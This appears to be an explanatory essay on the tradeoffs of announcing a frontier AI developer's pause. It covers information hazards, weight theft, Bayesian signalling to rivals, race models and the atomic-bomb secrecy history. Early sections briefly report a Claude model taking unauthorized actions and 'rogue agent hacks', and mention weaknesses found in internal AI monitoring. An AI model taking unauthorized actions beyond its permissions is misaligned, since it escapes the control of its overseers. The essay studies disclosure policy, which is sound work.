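# Announcing an AI pause as a signal that a dangerous capability exists

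## What a pause is and who is told about it

An AI pause is a developer's decision to stop or delay work on a model for safety or security reasons. Such decisions matter most at frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of them. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the training of its newest model by at least six weeks (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

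A pause usually begins when staff find or fear a dangerous capability. They may see a model break into a computer system without permission, or judge from earlier models that the next one will be able to. Some developers have specified in advance which capabilities should trigger a response. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes these "tripwire capabilities". When a model shows one, the company reports to its own governing bodies or to the government, tightens its protections, or halts development and release. Most of the thresholds were vague when that paper appeared. Only xAI had named the tests it would rely on in its framework, and it had not yet settled which scores would count. So an outsider who hears that a company has paused may not be able to look up what the company must have found.

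A developer that pauses has to decide whom to tell. Nobody outside can act on the warning or confirm that the work has stopped if the developer says nothing, but an announcement also reaches rivals who might build the same thing and thieves who might steal it.

In public debate, "pause" can also mean a halt by the whole industry. Amodei called such a halt infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which he announced Anthropic's delay. He prefers the term "pacing", which he had explained two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as building at a rate that leaves developers time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) called the term anodyne and pointed out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping. Both were slowing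 some releases and pausing some training, which is what a pause by a single developer usually involves.

### Where in the process a developer can stop

Developers build a model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Pretraining can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to Amodei's account in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Later training shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks or answers questions and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. The company and outside groups then run safety tests before the company releases the model. People inside the company can start using it well before release.

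A pause before pretraining tells outsiders only that the company plans a model. Nobody has that model yet, and nobody can say for certain what it would do. The company may be extrapolating from earlier models, or it may doubt that its security is good enough for what it expects to build. The news still has some value to competitors. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count early knowledge of a new pretraining run among the sensitive business information that a disclosure can give away. (A company that stops halfway through pretraining is in between: it has a partly trained model, perhaps already a capable one.)

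Any pause after pretraining implies that a capable model already exists. Anthropic's pause in summer 2026 was of this kind. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, the model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions. Readers could infer that the unreleased models existed, but not how capable they would be once finished.

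Stopping internal use is stronger evidence of a model's ability because of the work companies give to internal models. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by the privileged tasks it performs: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A developer is unlikely to give these tasks to a weak model, and it loses the model's help when it stops using it.

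A pause in release produces a withheld model, one that is finished or nearly finished but that the developer keeps from general release. Outsiders misread this kind of pause most easily, because the company may still use the model internally every day. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues for this reason against relying on release as the point of control. If a model has already taken over the company's AI research, it argues, intervening at release is too late, and meanwhile a gap opens between the models the public knows and the ones the company uses. A company can truthfully say that it is holding a model back while it continues to use that model.

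### Who learns of a pause, and when

A pause is public if the developer announces it when it begins or soon after. Announcing it later is delayed disclosure, which often happens once the pause is over and the company can describe the problem together with the remedy. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause this way, around the start of September.

A developer could instead tell only governments or evaluators. Some legal channels already exist. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither this law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what developers must disclose about internal deployments. Embedded evaluators, a newer channel, are independent assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Amodei compares them to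 bank supervisors, who sometimes work among a bank's own staff, and wants them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. A company can also warn its peers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker Nvidia's plan to notify other developers of severe hazards through its security bulletin.

The last possibility is a secret pause, known only inside the company or to a few outsiders who have promised silence. A pause reported confidentially to a regulator is still secret, since rivals and citizens do not learn of it, but the regulator could later confirm that it took place.

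Those announcing a pause choose how much to tell separately from whom to tell. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in its workshop favoured sharing general findings about risks widely while keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Similarly, the public can get a one-sentence announcement of a pause while an evaluator gets the test results.

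### What outsiders can learn from an announcement

If a company announces that it has stopped work because its model can do something dangerous, outsiders may learn up to four facts.

One thing a rival can learn from a pause announcement is that the capability is feasible. Before the announcement, the rival may have wondered whether anyone could build it with present methods. Afterwards, the rival has the word of a company that appears to have done so. The strength of this feasibility signal depends on the kind of pause. A decision to withhold a model is based on test results, whereas a decision to delay pretraining is based on a forecast, even if well-informed people made it.

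An announcement may also show roughly how the developer reached the capability. If a company halts one class of reinforcement learning and leaves the rest running, competitors can guess which training produced the capability. Charnock and colleagues see the same risk in reports on internal use, which could show where in the training process a company uses its own models, or alert a competitor to a use it had not thought of.

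Companies that pause may also differ in how close they are to the capability. One may have it today, another may expect it in its next model, and another may fear it within a few years. Announcing a delay with dates reveals part of a company's schedule, which can affect rivals in opposite ways. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a game-theoretic study, finds that competitors who learn of each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or discover that they are close, which raises the risk.

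The fourth fact is who holds the capability. This matters more to someone who would rather take an existing model than to a rival who plans to build its own.

The four facts can be disclosed separately. A government could let the industry know that a capability is feasible by warning that some laboratory has reached it, without saying which one. A company that announces a pause without giving a reason does roughly the reverse, because everyone then knows which laboratory to look at but not what to look for.

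*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the usual vocabulary for such risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards by the form the information takes and by the kind of harm it does. Two of the forms bear directly on feasibility. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without the details, because a well-prepared developer can work them out. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. In an attention hazard, the idea is already public, and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. For example, if a country talks constantly about its defences against viral attack, an enemy choosing among countless weapons may conclude that viruses are the promising ones.

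Announcing an AI pause can give rivals a new idea or draw their attention to a known one. If people have speculated openly about a capability for years, as they have about automated hacking, the announcement adds little to the idea itself. But a rival can still learn from it which of many possible lines of research deserves its computing power.

Some of Bostrom's other categories also apply to a pause. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, and an announcement detailed enough to show the method starts to approach one. A knowing-too-much hazard arises when having information makes someone a target, and the location signal puts a developer in a similar position. A signaling hazard arises when an action reveals a hidden quality of whoever performs it. Even an unannounced pause may do this, because outsiders may draw conclusions from an unexplained gap in a company's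 releases. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. His paper catalogues these harms but does not try to establish how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness.

### Model weights

The location signal matters largely because a thief needs only a set of files. Current AI models consist mainly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. After training, the weights can stay fixed, and running the model means putting an input through a long calculation that uses them. Anyone who copies the weights and performs the same calculation on another computer therefore has a model with the same abilities.

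Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of their day. A thief with the weights would also need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure of the calculation. RAND put the computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights and harder to guard, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights themselves. These prices are old, but the reason for the gap still applies, since a thief gets the result of all the data, computing and research that went into the training without paying for any of it.

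A thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company can monitor how customers use its model and cut off those who abuse it, but it cannot do this with a stolen copy on someone else's machines. The copy does not include the training data or the skill needed to build a successor, so the thief gets only the capability the model had when it was stolen.

It is hard to say how likely such a theft is. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that security at some companies may not withstand sophisticated attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked a national strategy to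 deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance, and placed tamper-proof hardware for storing weights in the top ten.

A pause also affects how easily a model can be stolen. RAND notes that commercial models must be constantly available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A withheld model has no customers, so its developer can isolate it more thoroughly, provided that internal use has also stopped or been restricted. If the pause comes before pretraining, there are no weights to steal, and a thief can only learn from the announcement where to look later.

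### The case for publicity and the case for secrecy

Those who favour publicity argue that a danger found at one company concerns everyone building similar models. Other developers cannot match a pause they have not heard of, and governments cannot ask for evidence of it. Disclosure also puts a company on record, so that outsiders can compare its later claims with its earlier ones, and it brings in people who may notice what the staff missed. Charnock and colleagues mention a researcher from the evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. Amodei adds that a company known for a responsible practice attracts recruits and its rivals then adopt the practice, which they can do only if they know about it. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues more broadly that secrecy about AI that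 equals the best humans at every cognitive task worsens both the risk of losing control of it and the risk of concentrating power in a few hands. Some advocates also doubt that silence protects much, since rivals may already be moving as fast as they can and foreign intelligence services may find out anyway.

One argument for secrecy is that a company cannot choose who hears a public announcement. A competitor that had neglected some line of research may take it up once it learns that the line leads somewhere, and a thief learns whose computers are worth breaking into. Details about safeguards can help attackers get round them, and Charnock and colleagues worry that they could also help misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. They also warn that competitors who see a company shift computing power towards internal use may feel compelled to speed up their own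 AI research. A pause gives the developer time for safety work, and it may lose some of that time if the news makes rivals hurry. Disclosure is also hard to reverse, whereas a company that keeps quiet can still announce the capability later.

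## How a rival reads an announcement and responds

What a rival learns from a public pause depends on what it believed beforehand and on how often developers announce pauses for other reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two. Suppose a frontier developer announces that it has paused work on a model because the model can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended networks without human help. A rival's new belief that the capability is feasible should be:

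P(feasible | announcement) = P(announcement | feasible) × P(feasible) ÷ P(announcement)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". P(feasible) is the rival's belief, before the announcement, that the capability is feasible. P(announcement) is the probability of such an announcement whether or not the capability is feasible.

### How far an announcement moves a belief

A rival might think there is a 30% chance that the capability is feasible (all numbers here are illustrative). It expects the developer to announce a pause with probability 0.6 if the capability is feasible. If it is not, the probability is 0.1, because developers sometimes misread their tests or exaggerate. The probability of an announcement is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 from the feasible case plus 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 from the infeasible case, or 0.25 in total. An announcement raises the rival's estimate that the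 capability is feasible from 30% to 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 72%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The rival began with odds of 3 to 7. The announcement is six times as probable if the capability is feasible as if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives 18 to 7, or 72% again. A rival that already thought the capability 90% likely to be feasible would move from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 54 to 1, which raises its estimate only to about 98%. Announcing a capability that everyone expects therefore reveals little about feasibility.

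The 0.1 matters as much as the 0.6. If rivals come to think that companies often announce pauses for publicity, and raise the 0.1 to 0.4, the same announcement lifts a 30% belief only to 39%. If pauses are equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays where it was. (A waiting period, a fixed delay after every new frontier model, works like this, because it happens whatever the model can do.)

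If developers customarily announce pauses, silence is also evidence. In the example, the developer says nothing with probability 0.4 if the capability is feasible and 0.9 if it is not, so a rival that hears nothing should lower its belief that the capability is feasible from 30% to 16%. If developers announced a tenth as often, with probability 0.06 if the capability is feasible and 0.01 if it is not, an announcement would still raise the rival's belief to 72%, but silence would lower it only to 29%. A developer that pauses secretly in an industry where others announce therefore misleads its rivals into underestimating how likely the capability is.

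A custom of announcing pauses does not make rivals more optimistic on average. In the example, the rival's estimate rises to 72% a quarter of the time and falls to 16% the rest of the time, so the average is still 30%. The rival's beliefs do become more accurate, but that is not very reassuring if the capability is dangerous, because the rival is encouraged mostly when the capability really is within reach.

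### When a belief becomes an investment

A rival with a new belief may still do exactly what it did before. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, provide a simple rule for when it will act. They model two firms racing for an innovation that may turn out to be infeasible. If it is feasible, each firm that keeps working succeeds at a constant average rate, λ. The winner earns a profit of m a year for ever, which at an interest rate of r is worth m ÷ r today, and research costs c a year. A firm breaks even when its belief in feasibility equals

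rc ÷ (λm)

and it should invest only above that threshold.

Suppose the prize is worth $40 billion today, the success rate is 0.5 a year if the capability exists, and research costs $10 billion a year. A rival then invests only if its belief that the capability exists is above 50%. At a belief of 30%, it expects to gain $6 billion for each year of work, which is less than the research costs, so it stays out. If the announcement raises its belief to 72%, the expected gain rises to $14.4 billion and it invests. The same announcement would raise a rival's belief from 10% to only 40%, which is still too low, and a rival at 90% was already investing. With these figures, the announcement brings in only rivals whose belief was between about 14% and 50%.

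An announcement can also keep existing competitors in the race. Firms that work without success gradually conclude that the goal is harder than they thought, and *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) shows that they then cut their research and may quit. In the example, a firm whose belief starts at 90% reaches the 50% threshold after about 4.4 years without success. If an announcement first raises its belief to 98%, it takes about eight years, so even a small change in a confident rival's belief may prolong its search by more than three years. AI companies change their methods too often for anyone to take that figure literally, but the effect exists whenever a rival might otherwise give up.

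So far the example leaves out that somebody else got there first. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) studies firms that do not know how hard their research problem is. When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, such a firm learns that it is behind and therefore less likely to win. It also has reason to think the problem is easier than it feared, or in Choi's words, "If you can do that, why not me?" Which effect is larger depends on the case. In the example, the rival at 72% still invests if being behind reduces the $40 billion prize to $30 billion, but stays out if the prize falls to $25 billion.

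An ordinary success shows competitors that the goal is reachable, but also that the leader is continuing its work. A pause gives them the same evidence that the goal is reachable, along with a chance to catch up, because the leader has stopped at least some of its work. Being behind is also less of a disadvantage in AI than in a race for a patent, because several companies can sell similar models at once. For both reasons, a public pause should encourage rivals more than an ordinary announcement of the same result would. But the stated reason for the pause can discourage a rival that takes the danger seriously, since it may expect higher safety costs and a smaller profit, or may even decide to match the pause.

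Choi adds that the model may explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. A company that uses a discovery shows competitors that they could make it too, so the company may prefer to leave it unused. Withholding an AI model can also keep competitors from learning what is possible, provided that the company does not say what it is withholding.

If a developer stops without giving a reason, rivals may conclude that the capability is infeasible. In Awaya and Krishna's model, a firm that quits reveals that it has lost faith in the project, and its rivals take this as bad news about feasibility. Awaya and Krishna mention a new kind of television display that looked very promising around 2006. Sony publicly abandoned it in 2009, and other firms soon followed. When an AI company drops a line of research without explanation, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the work failed or succeeded too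 well. Saying that it stopped "for safety reasons" removes that ambiguity, so much of the feasibility signal comes from the stated reason rather than the halt.

In Awaya and Krishna's model, a startup with poor information about feasibility can win more often than an established firm with good information, because the startup gains more from watching its rival. If the established firm is pessimistic, it quits early on its own judgment, and the startup sees it go. A startup whose own information is encouraging may carry on anyway, and sometimes it succeeds. The established firm rarely finds it worthwhile to wait and learn what the startup knows. When Awaya and Krishna change the model so that neither firm can see the other quit, the startup's advantage disappears.

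This suggests that public news about a leading developer helps most the competitors who know least. Those at the frontier run similar experiments and may already suspect what the leader has found, while a newcomer learns the leader's judgment without running the experiments. The model is only a partial guide to AI, however, because it assumes that the winner takes the whole market and that a firm that quits can never come back, whereas a developer that pauses usually means to resume.

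### Drawing attention to a capability

A rival that has never considered the capability has no prior probability to revise by Bayes' rule. Another may think the capability is 90% likely to exist and still have nobody working on it. An announcement can prompt either rival to start work by drawing its attention to the capability, which is the effect behind Bostrom's attention hazard.

The best-known example is a message about biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Zawahiri, who had been reading a book on the subject, wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ...". He said the enemy had done this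 by repeatedly voicing concern that anyone could make them from easily found materials.

The message comes from one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal's summary (2004) of Cullison's later account, thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop, which held nearly a thousand documents. The story of the theft depends on the seller's word, but the files have some independent support. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reported that, according to the Journal, US officials had confirmed the files were authentic, and that an intelligence official told the Associated Press al-Qaeda appeared to have used the computer.

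Even if the message is genuine, Zawahiri may have been wrong about where the idea came from. The Combating Terrorism Center article names a possible source for his remark, a television appearance in November 1997 in which William Cohen, the US defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. Bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, months before Zawahiri wrote. So the warnings at most directed al-Qaeda's existing wish for such weapons towards one kind. They also included the claim that the materials were easy to get.

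That claim proved too optimistic for al-Qaeda. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, but he could not obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion in late 2001 forced the group to abandon it. The warnings may have started the programme, but they did not give al-Qaeda the skill or materials it needed. A rival AI company already has researchers, computing power and data, so redirecting its attention is likely to achieve much more.

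### Whether better-informed rivals take more risks

A rival that decides to compete must also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

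Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team succeeds, a team receives 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then worked out how much safety each team would choose, given what the others choose, under three assumptions about information: no team knows any capability, even its own; each knows only its own; or all of them know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

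| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know their own capabilities, because a team that doesn't know whether it is weak or strong has no special reason to gamble. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones cut safety to compensate. This can cause a disaster only if a weak team wins, which requires all the others to be weak too. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leading team sets its safety equal to its lead divided by its enmity, the point at which the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, while one that is 1 or more ahead can take every precaution.

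A public pause moves a race partway from private to public information. That increases the danger in the table's upper row but reduces it in the lower row, which describes rivals who care less about losing, in a race where skimping on safety gains more ground than skill does. The paper's abstract states without qualification that more information about capabilities means more danger. That is true of the step from no information to either private or public information, but the formulas do not support it for the step from private to public, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper. They also note in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that rivals need to reach agreements.

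The number of competitors matters at least as much as what they know about one another. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and public information, adding a third team raises the risk from 42% to 53%, which is a bigger increase than making private information public causes. If a pause announcement leads one more company to pursue a capability, the newcomer may therefore do more harm than anything the existing competitors learn about one another.

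Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and got a different answer. In the earlier model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. Their model has two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and the probability that state 1 wins is

e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

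where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, and m is a number they call decisiveness. If state 1 leads by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

In the plotted case with high enmity, public information is riskier than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. Two states that know they are evenly matched have a strong reason to cut corners if the smallest edge decides the race. As luck matters more, cutting corners gains them less, and both quickly become more careful. Under private information, a state that knows it is weak but cannot see its rival's strength gambles in the hope of catching up. More luck reduces that temptation only slowly, so public information becomes the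 safer condition as decisiveness falls.

Whether open knowledge of capabilities is dangerous thus depends on how much luck there is in frontier AI research, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness in new fields and early research, where success requires a search through many ideas, and high decisiveness when a technology is in its final stages or improves on an existing one. Much frontier work consists of larger and better-trained versions of known models, which suggests high decisiveness. A pause announcement may raise it further. A rival that learns that a familiar kind of training produces the capability can be more confident that extra effort will succeed, and so more tempted to save time on safety. If the announcement concerns something that no one yet knows how to reproduce, luck still matters a lot and openness is less risky.

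They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by running dangerous tests. Risk then rises under all three assumptions about information, because the loser tends to be the weaker and more reckless side, and each side has less reason to take precautions when the other can still cause a disaster. This version fits AI better than the one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since a company can lose control of a model during testing whether or not it is ahead.

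Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure of the real Soviet position might have prevented the race. Their example of public information between close competitors is Sputnik, the first satellite. The Americans had known of the Soviet programme but underestimated its progress. After the launch they gave their own satellite priority and had one in orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

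These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do little to test them. Sputnik went up in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, so it is hard to tell how much the Americans were responding to a public demonstration and how much to an unproven claim. No one in these cases announced a pause. Still, the missile race suggests that a developer that hints at an alarming capability without giving evidence may lead its rivals to overestimate its lead and take risks to catch up.

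Both race models leave out much of what a pause involves. They assume that someone can build the technology, so an announcement cannot signal that it is feasible. All the competitors are in the race from the start, so none can join in response to an announcement. The models also assume that either everyone knows everyone's capability or nobody does. But when a developer announces a pause, its rivals learn something about it and it learns nothing about them. The models also leave out theft, voluntary disclosure and agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues list most of these gaps as subjects for further work. The models of research races allow for doubt about feasibility and for firms that drop out, but not for a disaster that harms everyone.

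The most serious omission may be time. Each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can stop and let another catch up. Catching up is central to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that might deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A long pause by the leader could help it catch up sooner, whether or not the pause is announced. An announcement adds to the danger if it makes the lagging state hurry.

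A developer cannot assume that news of a danger will make its rivals careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes competitors that race and deploy early however large the shared catastrophe might be. The argument depends on how bad they think it is to come second. Rivals also learn from a warning how powerful the technology is, and those who see second place as intolerable may respond mainly to that power.

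*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how computing power, capability and a growing stock of safety knowledge change over time. It separates the danger of using a model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A developer that pauses training avoids the training danger for a while, but the danger from use continues if its staff keep using the model. Safety research done during the pause reduces both dangers later. However, any rival that starts or speeds up because of the announcement adds to the danger. A 1% monthly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 11% over a year, and a rival that has not seen the pausing developer's safety research may face a higher monthly chance than the developer does.

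## What the announcement of the atomic bomb gave away

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the most revealing thing anyone could publish about atomic explosives was that they exist. He thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. If he was right, a company that announces a pause over a dangerous capability gives away about half of its discovery.

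The atomic bomb is a good test case because historians have unusually full evidence of what outsiders learned about it and when. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. By then its scientists and leaders had learned about the American project from gaps in scientific journals, from spies, from the bombing itself and from an official American history of the work.

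### Keeping fission out of the journals

In January 1939, physicists in New York heard that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released new neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about such a reaction since 1933, and he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructed his campaign from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the need for secrecy with him.

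On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the work in Paris, that publication might have to stop and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed to stop it. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publishing the papers.

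The French then received a full scheme in a telegram of 31 March. Authors would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed to help.

Joliot refused to join the secrecy pact on 7 April. He and his colleagues disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. If someone else published first, they might lose the money they needed for work on nuclear power. An erroneous American news release had also led them to think that the main facts were already leaking.

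On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, more than enough for a chain reaction in principle. (The true figure is about 2.5.) Weart credits this paper with setting off official research in Britain and Germany. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their ministries. The paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. This episode supports Wiener because governments took an interest once a chain reaction looked likely, before anyone had built anything.

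Secrecy worked better in 1940. In February Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating that a reactor was probably possible, and asked the journal not to print it. A receipt from the editor, Tate (1940), gives the paper's title, which names uranium and carbon. The carbon was to be the moderator, the material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson then measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and the number was very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the number secret, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to.

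Later that year German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. By this time physicists in several countries suspected that a reactor could work if someone found a suitable moderator. Fermi had withheld the more useful fact that carbon was suitable.

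In the same months, Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process in June, without realizing its connection to bombs. Their article drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them, and within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on fission.

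### What Moscow learned from silence and from spies

Missing papers had also pointed to the bomb project before it was announced. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's anniversary note, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its research and build a bomb.

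Flerov was right, but the absence of fission papers was weaker evidence than his success suggests. American scientists were publishing less in general. TIME reported that voluntary censorship covered all American scientific publications and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice. Someone who knew this could have attributed the missing papers to ordinary wartime caution.

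German physicists had less need of such clues because they already knew that Americans were working on the problem, but this did not convince them that the work would succeed. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) reports that Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent scientist in Germany's uranium project, told officials in June 1942 that many of the best American laboratories were involved. But *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) says that by 1941 he thought a bomb would take many years and was probably beyond the wartime means of Germany's enemies as well. A rival programme is much weaker evidence that a bomb is feasible than a finished bomb is.

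Soviet scientists had also thought of a bomb without the help of Flerov's journals. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) asked for a military nuclear programme. It was Maslov's final attempt to persuade the Soviet leadership of an idea that leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticised. The government had heard the proposal but had little reason to believe it.

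In the summer of 1941 a British government committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Soviet intelligence had the gist of its report by the autumn. David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a standard history of the Soviet project, that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. Stalin started only a small programme, in late 1942 and early 1943, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Kurchatov read the stolen papers in March 1943 and reported that the problem looked solvable much sooner than Soviet scientists who had not seen them believed.

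Kurchatov still had trouble getting resources, and in a letter of 29 September 1944, held by the Wilson Center, he pleaded with Beria for more support. So for about three years Soviet leaders had reports that foreign experts thought a bomb feasible, and their own chief scientist believed those reports, yet they made only a modest effort. In June 1945 they received more valuable intelligence from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist spying for them at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He passed on a description of the plutonium bomb before anyone had tested one.

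### Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and the Soviet decision

On 24 July 1945, during the Potsdam conference, President Harry Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say it was atomic. Truman recalled that Stalin said only that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Stalin very probably knew what Truman meant. Marshal Georgy Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin talked that evening about telling Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, to hurry.

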